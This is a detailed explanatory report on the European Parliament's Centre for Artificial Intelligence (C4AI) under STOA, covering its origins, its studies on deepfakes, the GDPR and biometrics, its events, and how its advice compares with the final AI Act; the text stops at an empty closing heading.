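# The European Parliament's Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)

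## What C4AI was and how it was set up

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) was an advisory programme on AI inside the European Parliament, the elected chamber that passes EU laws jointly with the member states' governments. The Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) launched it in December 2019. Under the C4AI name, STOA published studies and briefings, held public events and kept a web page of AI material for members of the European Parliament (MEPs). During the same period, the EU wrote the AI Act, its general law on AI, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024.

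C4AI was mostly STOA working on AI under an additional name. Although it was called a centre, STOA's own accounts of it mention no director or research staff. Explaining C4AI therefore requires explaining STOA first.

### How STOA produces advice

The abbreviation STOA comes from an older name, "Scientific and Technological Option Assessment", used in a 1985 report in which the MEP Rolf Linkohr proposed such an office. The Parliament opened the office as a pilot project in March 1987 and made it permanent in September 1988, according to STOA's *History and mission*. STOA does technology assessment, which means studying a technology's likely effects on society to inform political decisions.

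Politicians run it through the STOA Panel, whose 27 members are the Parliament's Vice-President responsible for STOA and 26 other MEPs. Eleven of the Parliament's committees appoint these 26 for renewable terms of two and a half years. The Panel elects a chair and two vice-chairs, who prepare its meetings with the Vice-President. It meets every month in Strasbourg, according to STOA's *Documents* page, and any MEP may attend, but only Panel members vote. Some business doesn't need a vote. At the November 2018 meeting, for example, the Chair treated the agenda as adopted because nobody had asked to change it (STOA, 2018).

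A study begins as a proposal from a committee or a single MEP. According to STOA's *Projects* page, the Panel considers the proposal's relevance to the Parliament's work, its scientific interest, its fit with the Panel's priorities, and how much evidence on the subject is already available. The Panel can accept a proposal, change it, merge it with another or turn it down. If the study goes ahead, one or more Panel members oversee it.

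The daily work falls to the Scientific Foresight Unit, part of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department. The Unit mostly commissions and manages research. Outside institutes, universities, consultancies and individual researchers carry out most projects under contract, according to *European Parliament*, a profile of STOA by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices. The March 2020 study on the ethics of AI is typical. Bird, Fox-Skelly and four colleagues at the University of the West of England wrote it at the Panel's request, and the Unit managed it. Officials of the Unit write some publications themselves. Philip Boucher, for example, wrote *Artificial intelligence* (2020), a general introduction that STOA published three months later and that set out to cover both current and speculative techniques.

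The advice is independent in that outsiders usually write it, but politicians choose the questions and see the work before it is finished. STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) describes how Panel members hear the results of ongoing projects and give "feedback and further guidance" for completing the reports. The final product is a long study with a set of policy options, usually with a four-page "options brief" that summarises them. The Unit also writes two-page "What if" notes, each on one technological trend, its possible effects and the law it might need.

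### From the Panel's decision to the public launch

On 24 October 2019 the Panel elected its leaders for the first half of the new parliamentary term. The European Science-Media Hub's *Meet the new Members of the STOA Panel* (2019) records that Eva Kaili, a Greek Social Democrat who had chaired STOA since 2017, stayed on as Chair, with Christian Ehler of Germany and Ivars Ijabs of Latvia as vice-chairs. The Panel decided to create C4AI on 19 December 2019, according to STOA's *AI Repository* (2021), a list of publications that C4AI issued in January 2021. The annual report gives the same day for the centre's launch. Both documents date from more than a year later, but they agree and come from the body that took the decision, so 19 December 2019 is the date to use.

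Kaili made the centre public on 29 January 2020, at the close of a STOA workshop on AI in Brussels. She announced that the event marked the establishment of a specialised centre for AI under STOA's responsibility. Kritikos (2020) reported her words in *Artificial intelligence made in Europe*, on the EPRS blog, but did not mention the December decision. On 13 February, the Panel adopted "artificial intelligence and other disruptive technologies" as the first of its three thematic priorities for the term, ahead of the Green Deal and quality of life.

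Little seems to have happened publicly under the new name for most of 2020. A blog post presenting C4AI as a centre of dialogue and expertise on AI appeared only on 26 November, eleven months after the Panel's decision.

This slow start probably explains why later pages date C4AI differently. EPTA's profile puts the launch in 2019, while *Partnership on AI between STOA and OECD's Global Parliamentary Network*, from the European Chemical Society (EuChemS), gives 2020. On the Parliament's own blog, *STOA releases its second series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (Lekaviciute, 2022) dates the foundation to "early 2020", but in January 2021 *Digital revolution and legal evolution* (Kritikos, 2021) still referred to a "recent launch". These accounts don't seriously conflict. Counting from the decision gives 2019, counting from Kaili's announcement gives early 2020, and "recent" makes sense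 to anyone who first learned of C4AI from the November post.

The Parliament set up a second AI body in the same year that is easily confused with C4AI. The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of MEPs that studied AI's future effects on the EU economy and drew up political recommendations. C4AI came first. The political groups were still negotiating in February 2020 over whether to have such a committee, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees*. The Parliament created AIDA in June, and it held its first meeting on 23 September, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament’s AI committee held constitutive meeting*. AIDA had its own chair, the Romanian MEP Dragoș Tudorache, and Kaili is not among the four vice-chairs named in European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial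 Intelligence begins its work*.

The two bodies also produced different kinds of text. A STOA study sets out options and leaves the choice to MEPs, whereas AIDA took positions. The official summary of its final report, the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, lists things "Members are convinced" of, for instance that AI as a technology is not always the right thing to regulate. C4AI had no members who could take positions on the Parliament's behalf. It could supply AIDA with reading, though, and a broken link in the January 2021 repository to an internal server folder named "STOA-AIDA-tmp" is a small sign that it did.

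### Aims and web page

Kaili announced in January 2020 that the centre would coordinate efforts on AI, "set global standards", provide a public space for debate about how AI should be developed and used, and offer expertise on what AI can and cannot do and on its ethical, legal and social implications. Setting global standards was never realistic, since an advisory panel has no power to do so. By January 2021 the wording was more careful. C4AI now aimed to contribute to "the quality and coherence of discussion and policy-making", while the EU, rather than the centre, sought to influence global standard-setting. *New STOA series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2021) repeated this version in June, and it became the standard one.

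*STOA and the OECD Global Parliamentary Network join forces* (García Higuera, 2020) quotes a statement in which Kaili said C4AI would promote public trust, transparency and reflection on AI's development, and would "aspire to assist EU policy-makers in their legislative work".

What C4AI maintained from day to day was more modest. The annual report lists the contents of its web page:

- a repository of publications and online resources on AI, by STOA and by other EPRS services
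- an overview of legislation, covering the Parliament's resolutions and other EU policy documents on AI
- a glossary of AI terms

These are useful to a busy MEP or an assistant new to the subject, and they fit the aim of providing expertise. According to the report, C4AI also helped members follow technological trends and pending laws, including the AI Act, the Data Governance Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. For its aim of public debate, C4AI relied on events, which STOA had been holding on AI since at least 2017.

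C4AI pursued its aim of global influence mainly through a partnership with the parliamentary network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The STOA Panel agreed to the partnership in September 2020, and the partners announced it that December. García Higuera described it as including a "Legislative Observatory on AI" and joint communication projects. The annual report describes a joint event, a video and a series of three podcasts, and a second podcast series followed in 2022. The report's chapter on C4AI does not mention the observatory. The legislative overview on C4AI's page may be what became of the idea, though neither document connects the two.

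### What counts as C4AI's work

The annual report calls C4AI one of STOA's two "dedicated instruments". The other is the European Science-Media Hub, which STOA launched in 2017 to connect MEPs, scientists and journalists. C4AI had little separate organisation compared with the Hub. The Hub has its own website, and the report's staff list names a coordinator and four colleagues for it. The list has no heading for C4AI, and Boucher, Andrés García Higuera and Mihalis Kritikos, who wrote several of the blog posts that describe the centre, are listed as staff of the Scientific Foresight Unit. The report's description of the Unit's structure includes a secretariat, a foresight service and the Hub, but not C4AI.

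C4AI had no budget line. For 2021 the Parliament allowed up to €650,000 for all STOA activities, on every subject from crop protection to 5G. STOA committed €428,120 of it, or 66%, to 17 projects and to workshops, peer review and cooperation with other bodies. Two of the projects were studies under a four-year framework contract signed with 18 contractors in 2018. The other 15 were direct contracts, each negotiated with a single candidate. According to the report, the framework contract accounted for 41.2% of the year's money and the direct contracts for 40.5%. If those are shares of the sum committed, the average cost was roughly €88,000 for a framework study and less than €12,000 for a direct contract. The report does not give the share spent on AI.

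Instead, the report's one-page chapter on C4AI credits the centre with the events and publications in another chapter, on STOA's "activities relating to artificial intelligence and other disruptive technologies". That chapter covers eight studies and several workshops. Some of the studies are mainly about AI, such as those on deepfakes and on biometric identification. Others are about the legal liability of online platforms, hybrid threats or the battlefield of 2040, and AI is only one of their topics. At least two of the eight were under way before C4AI existed. STOA began the study on automation and the future of work in September 2019 and the one on hybrid threats in October. *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy*, a 2020 study in C4AI's repository, also predates the centre. It began in April 2019, according to EPTA's *Artificial intelligence* entry.

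The February 2022 edition of STOA's *AI Repository* has a wider scope still, with 59 entries under "Publications". They break down as follows by the service that produced them and by whether they appeared before C4AI's launch.

| Producer | Entries | Of these, older than C4AI |
|---|---|---|
| STOA | 33 | 12 |
| European Science-Media Hub (part of STOA) | 8 | 1 |
| Members' Research Service | 9 | 6 |
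| European Added Value unit | 6 | 2 |
| Global Trends unit | 2 | 2 |
| Impact assessment unit | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 23 |

Of the 59 items in the repository on C4AI's page, 18 came from EPRS services outside STOA and 23 were older than C4AI itself, the oldest by three and a half years. The repository is a good reading list, but it is not a record of what C4AI produced.

The list allows a rough check on the one claim that STOA made consistently about C4AI, that it was there to "intensify" STOA's work on AI. In the 26 months before the launch, STOA, excluding the Hub, published 11 of the listed items, five of them full studies. In the 26 months after, it published 21, of which 11 were studies and ten were two-page "What if" notes, so its output on AI roughly doubled. These figures don't show that the centre caused the increase. The Panel had made AI a priority, the Commission was preparing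 a law, and some of the later studies had begun before the launch. The compilers may also have searched more widely for recent items than for old ones. A new name could have helped to attract proposals and speakers, but the same staff could have done all of this without it, using the same kind of contracts.

Later accounts mostly attribute the work to STOA. The European Science-Media Hub's *STOA’s key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament’s legislative term* (2024) presents the AI work as STOA's own, and STOA's current page, *AI-related activities*, repeats C4AI's statement of aims almost word for word without the name. In practice, "C4AI's work" can only mean the studies, briefings and events on AI that STOA produced while it used the name, from December 2019 onwards, and this report uses the phrase in that sense. It includes projects that STOA had already started by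 then, but not publications by other EPRS services that C4AI only listed.

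## The studies and briefings: ethics, data protection, deepfakes and biometrics

STOA usually turned one piece of research into several products of very different lengths. For example, its project on deepfakes (realistic fake videos, sound recordings or pictures of people made with AI) produced all the usual ones.

### How STOA produced the deepfakes study

The project began in November 2020, according to STOA's *Annual Report 2021*, with Kaili and the Bulgarian Social Democrat Ivo Hristov as lead members. Seven researchers from four Dutch, German and Czech institutes did the work, and Boucher managed it for the Scientific Foresight Unit. Five months later, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which gave the researchers a draft law to comment on. They finished *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (van Huijstee, van Boheemen et al., 2021) in July, and STOA published it with an options brief.

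For most of the research, the team reviewed academic literature from 2019 to 2021, a short period because the word "deepfake" was so new, and 35 reports by organisations such as Europol, NATO and Mozilla. They also interviewed nine experts and looked at online forums where people make deepfakes. They then drafted policy options, which three expert reviewers checked.

STOA publicised the results in stages. Boucher (2021) announced them on the EPRS blog on 3 August in *New STOA study on deepfakes and European policy*. A "What if" note with a podcast followed in September. On 13 October, the European Science-Media Hub's *Fighting abusive deepfakes* (2021) combined the findings with other research on the online communities that write deepfake software. The Panel heard a presentation two days later.

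By then the members could no longer change the text, although the two lead members may well have seen a draft. The Panel heard about the biometrics study at the same meeting, but could still comment on it because it came out only in December. Five of the studies in the annual report's AI chapter went before a Panel meeting, three before publication and two afterwards.

The three main written products differ in content as well as length:

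| | Study | Options brief | "What if" note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 72 pages plus annexes | 4 pages | 2 pages |
| How deepfakes work | A full chapter, including the limits of detection | Nothing | A short explanation |
| Harms | Three worked scenarios and a list of 20 risks | A few sentences | One of the three parts |
| Policy options | 35 | 30 | None of its own, only a description of EU laws in preparation |
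| References | More than 300 footnotes | The study itself | A few links |

Every "What if" note has a question as its title and three parts, which cover a trend, its effects and possible laws. STOA has published these notes since 2015, including ten in 2021. In *What if deepfakes made us doubt everything we see and hear?*, Boucher (2021) first explained the technique. He then argued that the biggest victim might be the notion of truth, since people can now dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Finally, he covered the labelling rule in the draft AI Act and the rules on illegal content in the draft Digital Services Act, and warned that such measures couldn't deal with every risk. The note explains why the subject mattered, but not what the researchers thought was missing from the drafts.

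A busy member probably turned to the options brief, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021). It summarises the study fairly on the whole, but changes its meaning in three places. Van Huijstee and colleagues concluded that some deepfakes, such as those capable of inciting violence, would meet the draft AI Act's conditions for prohibited practices. In the brief, the same examples "appear to fulfil the criteria of high-risk applications", which the draft would have allowed under conditions. The researchers also wrote that bans on certain uses had been proposed in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, whereas the brief lists those countries as having such bans. Finally, the study's "critical discussion" of lifting anonymity on online platforms became an option to "lift some degree of anonymity". These changes look like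 accidents of shortening, but the first still matters because an MEP drafting amendments needs to know whether the experts thought the draft would ban such deepfakes or allow them under conditions.

### What the deepfakes study recommended

In 2021 many deepfake programs relied on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair two neural networks. One produces fakes and the other learns to distinguish them from genuine recordings. The producer improves when its fakes are detected, and the detector improves by training on the better fakes. Research on detection therefore also helps people make more convincing deepfakes. Van Huijstee and colleagues add that simple changes in production can make a detector much less reliable, and that online platforms compress videos, which can hide the traces detectors rely on.

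They worked through three scenarios: a pornographic video, a false political statement and manipulated court evidence. In each of them the harm could spread from one person to a group and then to society. The victims had rights on paper but found them hard to use, often because the perpetrator was anonymous. The researchers concluded that rules for the technology alone would not be enough, and they arranged most of their options by the stages in a deepfake's life:

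- **Technology:** make the suppliers of deepfake tools build labelling into them (the final AI Act does put a marking duty on suppliers), or class the tools as high-risk under the Act.
- **Creation:** narrow the exceptions to the labelling rule, and ban certain uses, such as pornography made without consent or deepfakes in political advertising.
- **Circulation:** oblige platforms to detect and label deepfakes, to remove them when a victim reports them, and to slow down sharing.
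- **Target:** give victims legal and psychological support through national advisory bodies, and add voice and facial data to the specially protected categories in data protection law.
- **Audience:** pay for media literacy and good journalism, and set up systems that let people verify a genuine recording.

The study's most useful argument is about the limits of labels. The draft AI Act relied on them for deepfakes and required the person using the system to add them. But a pornographic deepfake harms the woman in it even if it is labelled, and anyone with bad intentions can leave the label off. The exceptions for art, science and free expression were also so broad that many deepfakes might never have needed a label.

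It is less helpful on how to choose among its 35 options. The researchers say they present them all "without favouring one over the other", and they mention drawbacks where they found any. Yet in their conclusions they clearly favour some options over others, since they call some uses "categorically high-risk" and consider labels inadequate for them. One option is to make platforms run detection software, although the researchers' own evidence shows that detectors are easy to fool. They discuss the danger that automatic upload filters would restrict free expression, but a reader has to connect the chapters on detection and options to see this more basic problem.

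### Boucher's introduction to AI and the work on ethics

Boucher's 2020 introduction was instead meant to give MEPs enough understanding of AI to debate it sensibly. He divided the field into three "waves". In the first, "symbolic AI", human experts write explicit rules for a computer to follow. This works well for calculating tax, where the rules are strict, but badly for medicine, where there would be too many exceptions to write down.

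In the second wave, machine learning, a program works out its own method from data. Boucher compared the usual way of training a neural network to a hiker trying to get down a mountain in fog. The hiker can see only a metre ahead, takes the steepest way down, looks around and repeats. The program likewise makes the small adjustment that most reduces its errors, and it can get stuck, as the hiker can in a hollow halfway down. Boucher also showed how a system can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. One program that seemed to tell wolves from dogs was checking for snow in the picture.

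The third wave was speculative and included artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Boucher defined as AI that shows intelligence in a wide range of contexts. He thought AGI would need at least one fundamental breakthrough and would probably remain speculative "for many years to come", because existing systems didn't really understand the world, needed far more data than people do, and were poor at applying their abilities to new tasks. He noted in a footnote that such forecasts can also underestimate progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted in 2014 that a program might beat the world champion at the board game Go within a decade, and it took three years.

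This part of the study aged quickly. For written language, Boucher described predictive text, suggested email replies and programs that turn sports results into articles. A year later, STOA's deepfakes study covered GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could translate, answer questions and write news articles that people struggled to tell from human ones. Single models now work across so many subjects that they come close to his definition of AGI, or may already meet it. His explanation of how neural networks learn is still sound. So is his advice to say which kind of AI one means, since many arguments in Parliament could go wrong simply because people used "AI" for both a tax calculator and an imagined superintelligence.

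Boucher ended with more than 100 possible measures on regulation, technology and society, which were options for debate rather than a legislative programme. They included the basic choice between a law specifically for AI and rules that apply whatever the technology.

Two other studies from 2020 dealt with ethics directly. Bird and colleagues compared ethical guidelines from governments and other organisations with the problems AI was likely to cause. They found gaps on subjects such as the fair sharing of benefits, responsibility for harm, the exploitation of workers and energy use. In *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy*, the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe asked how to turn such principles into procedures. She treated the use of AI in public services as a social experiment, and proposed that organisations certify the quality of their data, carry out an ethical assessment before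 deploying a system, and record what they did in response. Her proposals are narrower than the others and easier to write into a law or public contract.

### Opaque systems and the right to an explanation

Explainability, meaning how easily people can understand why a system reached a decision, comes up in most of these studies. STOA had worked on it before C4AI existed. STOA's 2019 study *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* proposed public education and support for whistleblowers, stricter accountability for algorithms in the public sector, regulatory oversight with legal liability, and international coordination.

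Boucher separated four problems that people tend to lump together as a lack of transparency:

- Machine learning systems perform millions of calculations that even experts often can't put into human terms.
- Companies and political campaigns withhold information on purpose, for instance when an online shop estimates the most that each customer would pay and sets individual discounts accordingly.
- People may not know that they are dealing with a machine.
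- The public doesn't learn the full range of effects that developers intend or expect.

The two problems need different remedies. Better technical methods might help with the first, but they would not stop a shop from choosing to keep its pricing secret.

The study on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, treats explanation as a legal question. Kaili proposed the study, as Kritikos (2020) reported on the EPRS blog, and two researchers at the European University Institute in Florence wrote it. The project ran from December 2018 to June 2020 (EPTA, *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*), so it had been running for a year when STOA launched C4AI.

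Under the GDPR, organisations should collect personal data for a stated purpose and keep no more than they need, but developers of machine learning want as much data as possible and often want to reuse it for other purposes. The European Parliamentary Research Service acknowledges this tension in its options brief. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, Sartor and Lagioia (2020) nevertheless concluded that organisations can use AI while complying with the regulation. They thought the GDPR gave too little guidance to "controllers", the organisations that decide how to use personal data. They wanted more detailed and concrete rules, but saw no need for major changes to the GDPR.

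Sartor and Lagioia found the law ambiguous on whether people have a right to an explanation. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Where it allows such decisions, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. The binding articles also require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but an explanation of the individual decision is mentioned only in the preamble, which isn't binding on its own. Sartor and Lagioia read this as a recommendation rather than a clearly enforceable duty, and thought that controllers should explain individual decisions as far as is practicable.

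In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated credit assessment, that the person assessed can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. Sartor and Lagioia had correctly identified the law as uncertain on this point, but the ruling favoured individuals more than their reading suggested.

### Biometric identification

Gloria González Fuster and Michalina Nadolna Peeters of LSTS, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wrote STOA's biometrics study, which ran from October 2020 to December 2021. They started from the draft AI Act, according to the abstract in LSTS's *New study on biometrics & AI by STOA*. They examined three concepts from the draft, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, for example with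 live facial recognition in a street. Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups by features such as age or sex, and emotion recognition means inferring feelings from a face or voice.

Their main warning, according to STOA's annual report, was that lawmakers might concentrate on identification and overlook other uses that could seriously affect fundamental rights and democracy. For example, the draft defined emotion recognition as using biometric data, and biometric data as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A shop camera that guesses customers' moods but cannot identify them might therefore have escaped the rules, even though it could affect them in much the same way as one that can.

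The policy options were to clarify the concepts and the applicable law, add safeguards, and ban some practices. This is a good example of what legal technology assessment can do, because the Commission's published text had a gap and anyone could check the argument by reading the definitions.

The Parliament received another biometrics study in August 2021, which is easy to confuse with this one but was not part of C4AI's work. Pingen (2021), in *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*, reports that the Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs commissioned it for the committees on legal affairs and petitions. The study concentrated on the ethics of using biometric recognition and behavioural detection in public spaces.

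### The limits of the method, and what generative AI changed

These studies review literature and analyse law, then set out policy options. None includes original experiments. The method suits questions about what a law covers, and the deepfakes, GDPR and biometrics studies are strongest there, but it can't show whether a policy would work. In the deepfakes study, for instance, van Huijstee and colleagues neither tested whether viewers notice labels nor estimated what it would cost platforms to check every video. STOA says its studies "assess" options, but in this one the assessment of an option is usually a paragraph of reasoning. That was still useful to MEPs with a new draft law to consider and little time, as long as they didn't mistake plausible measures for proven ones.

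The method is also weak at prediction. Van Huijstee and colleagues forecast that, in the five years to July 2026, deepfake tools would become plentiful, easy to use and built into ordinary software, and harmful use would go from unlikely to moderately or highly likely. They were right about the direction of change. Paraschivoiu's *Telling right from wrong*, a guide on an EU digital skills website updated in August 2026, describes convincing images made in seconds, voices cloned from a few words, and fakes that are increasingly hard to spot by eye.

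They did not foresee how this would come about. Besides better algorithms and cheaper computing, they pointed to 5G networks, 3D sensors in phones and combinations of AI with 3D animation. Generative AI took over instead, including diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step and which anyone can direct with a written description. Boucher had observed in his "What if" note that whoever builds a great deepfake producer also builds a great detector, because a GAN's generator and detector improve together. Diffusion models removed that reassurance, since a standard one trains without a rival detector.

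The study's definition of deepfakes also now looks too narrow. To keep the subject manageable, the researchers limited it to media in which a person appears to say or do something. This excludes a fake picture of an explosion or a flooded city, which can mislead the public just as well.

The options that treated "deepfake technology" as a separate product are now the most dated. In 2021 it made some sense to treat a face-swapping program as something a regulator could list as high-risk. The same general-purpose generators now produce deepfakes, advertisements and holiday cards, so a regulator would have to cover all these uses or draw a difficult line between them. Support for victims, quick removal and a right of appeal have lasted better because they don't depend on how someone made the fake.

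## Events, expert advice and influence on the AI Act

Besides publishing studies, STOA tried to reach MEPs in person through workshops, a partnership with other parliaments and a board of outside experts. Some of these events took place while the AI Act could still change. The Act now includes several things the experts asked for, but it is hard to establish whether STOA is the reason.

### Workshops before the Commission's proposal

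Kaili announced C4AI at a workshop in January 2020, three weeks before the Commission published its White Paper on AI, which first set out several of the AI Act's main elements. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for digital policy, gave the keynote speech. According to Kritikos, MEPs filled the room and questioned her about data ownership, the GDPR, skills and cybersecurity.

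The event probably took place too late to influence the White Paper, since the Commission must have written most of it by then. Vestager told the audience that good AI needed an ecosystem of trust and an ecosystem of excellence, the two themes of the White Paper. She also favoured caution with high-risk uses, especially in healthcare and transport. The MEPs were mainly learning what the Commission had planned, which was still useful because they would later have to amend the resulting law.

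On 23 March 2021, four weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Act, STOA held a workshop with three EU-funded research projects on the ethics of new technologies. Despina Spanou, who ran the office of a Commission Vice-President, presented the Commission's plans for risk-based rules. The keynote speaker, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called for more sharing of knowledge and data for the public good. STOA's account of the workshop describes broad aims like this but no specific request about the Act's wording.

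### The partnership with the OECD's parliamentary network

STOA and the OECD's Global Parliamentary Network announced their partnership on 2 December 2020 at an online meeting. According to García Higuera, 120 members of parliaments from around the world and more than 100 parliamentary staff attended. Most attendees had no vote on EU law, but some of the MEPs who spoke were already working on AI legislation. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who was AIDA's rapporteur (the member who drafts a committee's report), discussed who should pay when AI causes damage. Ibán García del Blanco explained the Parliament's proposals on AI ethics, for which he was rapporteur. Alexandra Geese, a member of the STOA Panel, raised the lack of health data about women as a source of bias.

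The three podcasts that followed in 2021 were mostly conversations between MEPs and outside experts. In the first, Kaili discussed international cooperation with Anthony Gooch, who chaired the OECD network. The second covered how governments can protect rights without stopping companies from selling new products across the EU. The third, as Boucher describes it, moved from the many overlapping ethical principles to practical cases such as recruitment software, where accountability and discrimination problems might call for rules specific to AI. The podcasts were introductions for a general audience and lacked the detail an MEP would have needed to write amendments.

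### The advisory board's meeting on the draft Act

In July 2020, the STOA Panel decided to appoint an International Advisory Board (INAB) of outside experts, with a particular focus on AI and C4AI. By 2021 the board had 31 members from universities, international organisations, companies, civil society and think tanks, and Kaili chaired it. After an introductory meeting in February 2021, the board met the Panel on 24 June to discuss the draft AI Act. This was early enough to influence the Act, because the Commission had published the draft only two months before and the Parliament did not expect to start negotiating until 2022.

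*STOA meets its International Advisory Board to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Boucher and Pierer, 2021) reports that the board members broadly supported the draft but had many objections. One was that the draft relied on lists, both of the techniques that counted as AI and of many of the uses that counted as high-risk. The Commission could update both lists, but several participants feared that it would always be catching up with new technology, and suggested general criteria instead.

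The table compares the main points with the current Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the changes the EU made in July 2026.

| Point raised in June 2021 | Draft of April 2021 | AI Act in December 2026 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of techniques will date quickly as a definition of AI | List in Annex I | A general description of what an AI system does (Article 3) | Yes |
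| So will a list of high-risk uses | List in Annex III | List kept, with an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk (Article 6) | Little |
| The draft neglects general-purpose AI | No specific rules | A chapter of duties for companies that supply general-purpose models (Articles 51–56) | Yes |
| Experts should advise on technical questions | No expert group in the text | A scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to risky models (Articles 68 and 90) | Yes |
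| The ban on manipulation depends on intent | Covers intentional manipulation | Covers systems with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour (Article 5) | Mostly |
| Consumers cannot complain or get a remedy | No complaints procedure | A right to complain to the authorities (Article 85), but no compensation | Partly |
| National enforcement will be uneven | National authorities enforce the rules | Still national for most systems, but the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some systems (Article 75) | Partly |
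| Independent auditors should check systems | Companies mostly assess their own | Companies still assess most listed high-risk systems themselves (Article 43) | No |

The point about general-purpose AI has proved the most relevant. The draft regulated particular uses, such as sorting job applications, and some participants warned that this would miss AI that people can use for almost anything, and that such AI might become much more important. OpenAI released ChatGPT 17 months later. The final Act makes suppliers of general-purpose models document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Suppliers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

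The participants got most of what they wanted on manipulation. A company can now break the ban without meaning to change anyone's behaviour, if its system has that effect and is likely to cause significant harm. But unless the system exploits a vulnerable group, the ban covers it only if it uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, so intent can still matter. Legislators also added people in a difficult social or economic situation to the vulnerable groups the Act protects, but did not accept some participants' argument that AI makes every consumer vulnerable.

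The expert panel is weaker evidence of a change of mind, because the Commission had already said in 2021 that it would set up an expert group when it implemented the Act. The participants had wanted these experts to advise the AI Board, a body of national representatives, but the scientific panel mainly supports the AI Office.

The 2024 Act gave the AI Office responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment also made it the only supervisor of many systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. This should reduce differences in enforcement between countries for the biggest companies. A small firm's recruitment software still comes under a national authority, and some of these authorities may be stricter or better staffed than others.

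Other suggestions had mixed results. Participants feared that unclear duties would discourage people from sharing open-source AI, and the final Act exempts most open-source systems that are not high-risk. The Act also requires every EU country to have a "sandbox", where companies can try out new AI under supervision, although the 2026 amendment delayed the deadline to August 2027. Participants also worried about uses that are harmless individually but harmful in large numbers, such as targeted content, though the Act has no separate risk category for them.

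According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it keeps up to date, the July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for listed high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I to August 2028. There are therefore no practical results yet to settle the dispute over whether companies can be trusted to check their own high-risk systems.

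### Deepfakes and biometrics

The law came to match the July 2021 deepfakes study more slowly and less consistently. Article 50 of the final Act keeps the draft's labelling duty on users and adds the one on suppliers that van Huijstee and colleagues had suggested. However, the Act does not treat deepfake tools as high-risk or ban deepfakes in political advertising.

Their suggested ban on pornographic deepfakes made without consent was not in the 2024 Act. The EU added it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Parliament approved by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers tools meant for making such material, and general image generators that can foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. This partly solves the problem of separating deepfake tools from ordinary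 generators, because a company can legally sell the same generator if it adds the safeguards. The ban does less to stop private individuals who make fakes at home, since the Act's rules for users exclude purely personal use.

The preamble attributes the ban to the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024. The study had made the case for a ban five years earlier, but legislators say they acted because of harm that had since become visible.

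The Act matches the biometrics study more closely, with both the clearer concepts and the bans on some practices that González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters had asked for. The final definition of biometric data no longer requires that the data can identify someone, so the rules on emotion recognition cover a shop camera used only to infer moods, as long as it processes personal data. The Act also bans most emotion recognition at work and in education, and systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.

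### The 2022 study of public and private duties

STOA's most detailed work on the draft AI Act, *Regulatory divergences in the draft AI act* (2022), compared the duties of public authorities and private companies. Ilina Georgieva, Tjerk Timan and Marissa Hoekstra of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, presented their findings to the Panel in March 2022, about a year after the proposal. STOA published the study that May with an options brief.

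The researchers found that the draft AI Act often treated similar uses differently depending on who was responsible. For example, it banned public authorities from social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personality and treating them worse as a result, but allowed companies to do comparable things under the high-risk rules. The researchers thought the risks were much the same, since a person has little power against either a public authority or a large company. They added that democratic checks often restrain a public authority more effectively than self-regulation restrains a company.

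The draft AI Act classed software that police used to detect deepfakes as high-risk, while deepfakes themselves needed only a label. EPTA's *Regulatory divergences in the draft AI act* quotes the researchers as calling this a "peculiar divergence".

They also argued that telling people about an AI system does not protect them unless they can act on the information. A victim would have to notice the harm, work out which part of it the AI had caused, and quantify it. The researchers cited SyRI, a risk-profiling system that the Dutch state used until a court stopped it, partly because nobody outside could check how it worked. They wanted the Act to link its transparency duties to legal remedies and a right to withdraw, and to require assessments of a system's effects after it had been in use.

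The final Act extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to companies as well. It also took police deepfake detection off the high-risk list. But the ban on live facial recognition in public places still applies only to law enforcement, with exceptions. The Act contains no general right to withdraw from an AI system. It requires some users to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but before they start using it rather than afterwards.

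### Did STOA's advice shape the Act?

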